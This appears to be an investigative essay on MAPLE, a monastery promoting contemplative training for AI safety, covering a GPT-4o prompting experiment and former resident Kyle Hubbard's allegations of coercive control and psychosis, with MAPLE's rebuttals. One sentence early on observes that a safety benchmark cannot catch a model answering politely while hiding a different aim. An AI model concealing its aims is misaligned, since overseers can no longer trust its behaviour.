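They sketch a three-level mathematical model of mindfulness. The lowest level represents what the system perceives, the middle one where its attention is, and the top one its awareness of that attention. Each higher level adjusts how much confidence the system places in the observations below it. In principle, such a system could catch its attention drifting towards a bad subgoal and redirect it, much as a meditator notices a stray thought and returns to the breath.

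Their experiment was much simpler. They prompted GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to reflect on the principles, and scored its answers on AILuminate, a benchmark for how safely models respond to hazardous requests. The prompts improved its performance, particularly when they combined the principles.

This is a modest result in favour of contemplative ideas. The model had already learned a great deal about Buddhism from its training data, and the prompts drew on that without giving it the three-level architecture or changing its underlying goals. A benchmark of risky requests also cannot detect a model that answers politely while hiding a different aim. To show that the Buddhist content matters, researchers would need to compare the prompts with equally long and careful secular ones, and to test stronger models in situations where misbehaving is rewarded.

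The experiment tested prompts, not MAPLE's training or its effect on researchers. If anything, a strong result would weaken the monastery's case. Laukkonen and his co-authors took their principles from published texts and neuroscience, so if those are enough to make AI safer, monastic training isn't needed for that purpose. MAPLE could run its own version by asking long-term residents, secular ethicists and ordinary engineers to write instructions for the same model, then having outsiders score the results without knowing who wrote which instructions. If the residents' instructions did no better, that would count against the idea that a trained mind is the missing ingredient.

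### The Quakers and the time available

According to Herschel, MAPLE likes to cite the Quakers' part in abolishing slavery. The Quakers are a good precedent because they were a small religious group with demanding practices that helped change the law of an empire, but the difficulty is that this took a long time.

Four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery to their fellow Quakers in 1688. The Quakers' main body in Philadelphia did not forbid its members to own slaves until 1776, 88 years later. Britain outlawed the slave trade in 1807 and passed the Act abolishing slavery in most of its empire in 1833, 119 and 145 years after the protest. Daniel Thorson, speaking for MAPLE's side in 2023, expected artificial general intelligence within ten to twenty years if it was possible at all. Even twenty years is less than a quarter of the time between the Germantown protest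 and the Philadelphia ban.

MAPLE's supporters could fairly count from as late as 1787, when a mostly Quaker committee in London launched the national campaign against the slave trade. The campaign won its first great victory twenty years later, which just fits Thorson's outer limit. But by 1787 the Quakers had congregations on both sides of the Atlantic and had been arguing about slavery for a century. MAPLE has one small monastery and, according to the fellow, is still designing its religion.

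Ideas spread faster now than in the eighteenth century, and a few companies build the most advanced AI, so a new religion would not have to convert a whole nation to make a difference. But the abolitionists could keep trying after decades of defeat, which Forall's followers could not do if AI had already killed everyone.

Herschel doubts that the Quakers deserve so much credit and thinks economic incentives had more to do with abolition than cultural progress did. Historians have debated this for generations. Herschel also points out that most of the many religious revivals of the past two centuries produced little beyond a few decades of devotion among their members, and sees no plausible case for MAPLE succeeding "in the time we have".

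MAPLE's case is stronger in the fellow's gradual scenario, because a slow transition would leave time for a religion to spread. Governments and secular researchers would also have more time, so MAPLE would need to show what its religion adds to their efforts.

The Quakers also had a simple demand. By 1776, a member in Philadelphia who kept slaves could lose his place in the community, and everyone knew what obeying the rule meant. MAPLE asks people to become wise, and it is much harder to tell whether an engineer has done so. The clearest early sign that MAPLE was following the Quakers' path would be a group of engineers turning down lucrative AI work because their religion forbade it.

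## What former residents report about the training, and how MAPLE answers

MAPLE judges people, teachings and AI systems by whether they are trustworthy, and it offers its training as the way for people to become trustworthy. Its residents have tried that training for years, so its effects on them are evidence about MAPLE's plan for AI. If residents leave wiser and kinder, Forall's views on what machines need are worth considering, but if they leave ill, or have learned to mistake agreeing with their teacher for seeing clearly, an AI that met MAPLE's standard might have the same fault.

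### Kyle Hubbard's account

Kyle Hubbard, who signs as Sky, wrote the 2026 letter. He lived at MAPLE for about three and a half years from May 2020 and attended 26 retreats of a week or two, as well as two solitary retreats, the first of 39 days and the second of 77. He talked in depth with dozens of other former residents and apprentices. About half of his quotations come from recordings or writings that he links to. The rest come from memory, and he says he remembers most of those clearly and that some are close paraphrases. A few friends paid his living expenses while he wrote, but he says they did not guide his conclusions.

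Hubbard calls going to MAPLE the best decision he ever made and leaving it the second best. He credits the place with lifelong friendships, freedom from old addictions and profound spiritual experiences, and he saw other people become less anxious, healthier and more focused. He thinks the training both helped and harmed most residents.

Many of his complaints are about Forall's sole authority. Forall chairs the board, and its other two members are his former students. According to Hubbard, Forall told residents, "This is a dictatorship, and I'm the dictator." When some of them objected to the turn to AI in 2023, he compared them to McDonald's staff: "You flip the burgers or you quit."

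Residents were also exhausted. Hubbard estimates that most slept about six hours a night in ordinary weeks and five on retreat. After members of the leadership asked for more sleep, Forall imitated them in a whining voice in front of the community. Once, when a resident's head nodded during a talk, Forall ordered everyone to look at his face for the remaining ninety minutes. Each time he caught someone looking away, he made the whole room stand up and sit down, which happened about twenty times.

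Hubbard accepts that the catastrophes Forall talks about, such as AI and nuclear war, are real dangers, but he objects to how Forall uses them. In the 2020 talk to newcomers in California, Forall told them that "if you're not horrified right now at yourself, then you're not listening". His talk the next day lasted three hours and, as Hubbard remembers it, was all praise and love. About a year later, Hubbard heard the director say that newcomers' retreats were deliberately designed this way, with shame first and affection at the end.

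People who left with doubts became cautionary tales. One resident who was leaving early offered to stay for several weeks to hand over their work, but Hubbard says the leadership gave them 24 hours to leave. In a story on MAPLE's website, Forall tells another resident that this person had "taken your love, and betrayed you". People who stayed learned to treat their distrust of Forall as a delusion. Hubbard did this himself, focusing on his breath whenever the distrust arose.

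The charge most relevant to AI is about how Forall measures trustworthiness. Hubbard says Forall made a scoring system for it, and that a resident's standing affected their rank and access to solitary retreats. One criterion was "do you trust your teacher?" Forall added that it was fine not to, but that such people should train elsewhere. That is sensible advice for a student choosing a teacher, but the criterion is useless as a measurement in the most important case, when the teacher is untrustworthy, because residents who correctly notice this lose points.

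### Whether the same charges would condemn any monastery

Hubbard argues that MAPLE is a high-control group, a term often used as a synonym for "cult". He organises his evidence with a model by Steven Hassan, a therapist who left the Unification Church and has spent decades helping people leave similar groups. The model covers control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. Hubbard counts the short nights and the pressure to make lifelong commitments as behaviour control, and Forall's rule that any other teachers residents study must be Asian and ordained as information control. He counts the use of "clarity" to mean agreement with MAPLE as thought control, and the swings between praise and humiliation as emotional control.

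Some of Hubbard's evidence comes from MAPLE itself. Its quarterly report for autumn 2025 describes a "benevolent surveillance system", which times residents' chores and posts the results. Hubbard says a microphone now also records residents' private interviews with Forall. MAPLE says this lets residents get the recordings by email instead of having to bring their own device.

Herschel replied that Hubbard's factual claims seemed broadly true but that the model he used, Hassan's, was "sort of assuming the conclusion", because it would condemn MAPLE's methods even if they were appropriate. In *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community*, Herschel had already pointed out that monasteries in both East and West use sleep deprivation, intensive indoctrination and heavy demands from peers and an abbot.

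Herschel is right that the model identifies control, not harm, and that some people want to be controlled. Another commenter compared MAPLE to the military, which many recruits join because it will take over their lives and make them into someone else. Recruits then have to decide whether they want this particular organisation to shape them, which is hard to judge from inside. But Herschel's objection doesn't show that MAPLE is harmless. As a third commenter noted, one could defend Heaven's Gate the same way, since its actions made sense within its own beliefs, and its members killed themselves in 1997.

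A comparison with other strict monasteries would be more useful. Hubbard concedes that short sleep, mandatory work and dress codes are common in the stricter monasteries in Japan and in some American ones. He has visited four others, and says that none of them combined these practices with public mockery, surveillance and hostility to outside teachers. Since leaving, he has also done a 90-day retreat under a different teacher, which did not leave him feeling destabilised the way MAPLE had. He was a more experienced meditator by then, so this is weak evidence, but it bears on Herschel's question.

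### The psychosis estimate

Hubbard personally knows five residents who he believes had some sort of psychosis during or after their training. Two of them needed involuntary hospitalisation. Five cases among about 35 residents is a rate of 14%, which he calls drastically higher than the lifetime rate of about 3% among American adults.

His denominator is too small. Thirty-five is the peak number of residents at one time, but people came and went, and the five cases occurred over about five years. If 100 different people trained there in that time, the rate would be 5%. That number is plausible, since Hubbard says that many hundreds of people have spent months or years at MAPLE over more than 15 years. Even 300 people over 15 years would average 100 every five years.

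The 3% is also the wrong comparison because it covers a whole lifetime, and this error favours MAPLE. Suppose that all of a person's risk falls within 20 years of early adulthood, when most residents come. The risk would then be 0.15% a year, and the expected number of cases among 100 people followed for five years would be 0.75. Five cases is nearly seven times that, whereas 14% is less than five times 3%. Correcting both mistakes therefore increases the excess over the expected rate, even though it lowers the percentage of residents affected. Hubbard is also sure that he missed some cases, which would increase the excess further.

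Hubbard admits that he isn't sure about each diagnosis and that others would disagree with some of them. He describes paranoia and grandiose beliefs, which may be hard to tell apart from intense religious experience at a monastery that hopes to save the world. If only the two people who went to hospital had psychosis, the probability of at least two cases occurring by chance would be about one in six, on the same assumptions. This comparison is somewhat biased in MAPLE's favor, because the 3% figure includes people who never needed hospital treatment.

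An excess also wouldn't prove that the training caused it, since places like MAPLE may attract fragile people. Herschel thinks most residents arrive already traumatised, that MAPLE traumatises nearly all of them "at least a little bit", and that they probably leave about as badly off as they came, or slightly better. If MAPLE attracts vulnerable people, it has more reason to screen them. Hubbard says there was no mental health screening for the 2020 newcomers' retreat, where one of the five guests had a psychosis-like episode.

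### Earlier complaints

In December 2021, a former apprentice at Oak, MAPLE's California branch, published an open letter that reported a sexual assault there and a poor institutional response. *An Open Letter to the Monastic Academy and community members*, the forum post that shared it, also refers to accounts of negligence and of emotional, psychological and spiritual abuse over ten years. Hubbard admits that, under a plan worked out with the leadership, he had earlier got the apprentice to sign a waiver against suing without reading it, and he has since apologised to her. People rarely invent admissions like that, so it makes his account of how MAPLE handled complaints more credible.

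MAPLE published questions and answers in response, and someone speaking for its side on the forum agreed that MAPLE and Oak had "messed up in some big ways". This person said that Oak had been closed for about a year and its leaders had lost their positions. Oak had also sent out an apprenticeship agreement without the clause against romantic or sexual contact between trainees, and MAPLE had corrected the form. A board member was to oversee an internal investigation. The letter's author objected that the board member had financial and family conflicts of interest, and asked for an outside investigator.

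In January 2022, Forall asked a resident with training as a therapist to interview former trainees. Eleven of them described powerful retreats and a close community, but also panic attacks, hospital visits and severe distress caused by the teachings on societal collapse. They said leaders treated criticism as the critic's psychological projection. The resident's review proposed exit interviews and an accountability board. According to Hubbard, Forall never replied to the resident and told the community months later that the review "lacked clarity".

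Hubbard still supported Forall that month. In *What is MAPLE to me?*, which he sent to the board, he called the monastery "a refuge" and wrote that Forall "knows what he is doing when pushing us". He also called the training exhausting and sometimes triggering, and mentioned that a few people had called Forall's teaching style totalitarian. His two letters describe the training in mostly the same way, but he changed his mind about whether it was good for people. Current residents' gratitude should therefore carry limited weight, and perhaps former residents' regret should too.

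In 2023, former members sent the board a report of about 50 pages with testimony from more than a dozen people, including two of MAPLE's cofounders. Two board members resigned, and two of Forall's former students replaced them. That September, Hubbard left with a group that included the executive director. Hubbard gives the group's size as seven in one place and eight in another. In two stories on MAPLE's website, Forall tells a resident who thought many people had left that only one or two had. In one of them, he refers to people who left "due to these events", so he may have been disputing why people left rather than how many did.

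### What MAPLE and its defenders say

MAPLE published an official response to Hubbard's letter and also posted it in its newsletter, Inside Maple. In November, Goldenberg, a resident of more than five years and former head of operations, wrote a much longer defence, *The Case for MAPLE*. Goldenberg (2026) argues that a fundamental bias in the mind perpetuates existential risk, that monastic training can correct it, and that MAPLE is doing this well, and calls the harsh criticisms "spurious or confused". Goldenberg is leaving in a few months, wants nothing further from MAPLE, and expects that the post could damage future job prospects. This is good evidence of sincerity, though Goldenberg is also defending a place they helped to run.

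Goldenberg asks readers not to skip ahead to the replies to Hubbard, because those replies depend on the earlier argument about existential risk. That is fair if the dispute is over whether the hardship was worth it, but the argument doesn't help settle the factual question of whether the leadership gave someone 24 hours to leave.

One factual dispute beneath Hubbard's letter concerned Shinzen Young. Hubbard had written that Young set conditions for his support before the two sides broke off formal ties, including that Forall talk less often to trainees about societal collapse. By Hubbard's account, Forall then called a meeting and derided Young in front of everyone. Another person who was there remembers Forall welcoming the concrete advice, reading out Young's three points and asking the community to consider them. This person says that MAPLE adopted some changes and later invited Young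 to lead an ordination, which Young declined. Hubbard answered that Forall's question to the community was largely rhetorical, and that two senior staff met him the next morning to urge him to get professional help. The other attendee mentioned checking the recording, so MAPLE may be able to settle the dispute.

Hubbard has also given ground. After Goldenberg objected to his account of MAPLE's ideas about AI minds, he withdrew the word "deity".

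Other students remain loyal. The student who wrote about mopping the main hall joined the Monastic Academy within weeks of Hubbard and still calls Forall "my teacher to this day and onwards". One commenter knew someone who had lived there many years ago and had been unusually assertive in giving Forall feedback. That former resident said Forall took the feedback into consideration. Forall may have become less open to criticism since then, or may respond better to people who aren't afraid of him.

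MAPLE's members have been less careful when talking about critics in general. In a video MAPLE uploaded in 2026, a longstanding member attributed the reports against it to "self-sabotage" and to young people with problems "biting the hand that feeds you". A resident's recruitment post called the word "cult" a "psyop", although MAPLE has at times called itself a cult and said the world needs more of them. These replies don't address any particular incident, and they resemble what Hubbard accuses MAPLE of doing.

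Sam Kriss profiled MAPLE in the New Yorker in November 2026. The subtitle, as listed in ponder's *The Buddhist A.I. Sect That Wants to Take Over Silicon Valley*, describes MAPLE's "secret mission" as "much stranger" than its public one. Hubbard says that after the magazine's reporter visited, MAPLE expected a hit piece and published a newsletter portraying him as an evangelist for the "mainstream cult".

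Creative Good's *The cult* (2026) summarizes the profile and reports that the founder tells followers to cut off all contact with the outside world. But Hubbard himself says that residents could call their families and had holidays, and that their outside contacts dwindled because they were tired and the monastery was remote. He doesn't believe that MAPLE forbids residents to talk to former members. A week after Creative Good's summary, LiFO's *Μια σέχτα στην Αμερική θέλει να σώσει την ανθρωπότητα από το AI* (2026) ("A sect in America wants to save humanity from AI") told Greek readers that the leader hopes to "conquer" Silicon Valley.

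### Whether extreme stakes can justify harm

According to Hubbard, Forall once asked a roomful of residents what proportion of students could acceptably be traumatised: "is it 20%? 50%? 100%!?!" Hubbard also reports that Forall said he would tolerate trauma that left a student permanently unable to take part in the economy.

Herschel, who was not there for that conversation, had made a milder version of the argument in 2025. Herschel argued that if the AI race will probably end the human species, people should be more willing to accept harm to those who try to stop it, especially if the harm is modest. Herschel gave the example of special forces soldiers, who come away traumatised, and said that no reasonable person thinks this is never acceptable.

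A commenter called this reasoning "Pascal's abuser", after Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability seems to make paying worthwhile. An abuser can make the same argument about saving the world. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction is worth eight lives on average, which might seem to excuse a good deal of trauma. If the chance is one in a trillion, it is worth less than a hundredth of a life. Nobody can tell which estimate is closer for a small monastery in Vermont, or whether it might make things worse by burning out people who would otherwise have done useful work.

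In a recorded talk that Hubbard released, Forall recounts telling people as a young man that he wanted to kill them and their families. Hubbard says Forall has often described this as his life's purpose from age nine to nineteen, meant to protect the rest of life from humans, until he came to see awakening all beings as a better alternative. Hubbard adds that Forall still considers the earlier aim ethically defensible.

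The comparison with special forces also assumes that the harm is a by-product of training that works, and Herschel doesn't think MAPLE's training works. Another commenter doubted that a place run like this could make good progress on AI safety research, or on most other intellectual work. Hubbard also says that Forall has nobody above him, whereas military commanders answer to someone else.

Herschel conceded that "Pascal's abuser" might have exposed a hole in the argument, then argued from consent that adults may choose to attempt something very hard, such as founding a company or competing as a bodybuilder, even if the most likely result is burnout and some psychological damage. Herschel had earlier described MAPLE as "pretty careful" about getting informed consent. But in an edit to the new argument, Herschel noted that MAPLE doesn't tell people to expect moderate psychological damage,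 and that people aren't really told to expect it in the other pursuits either.
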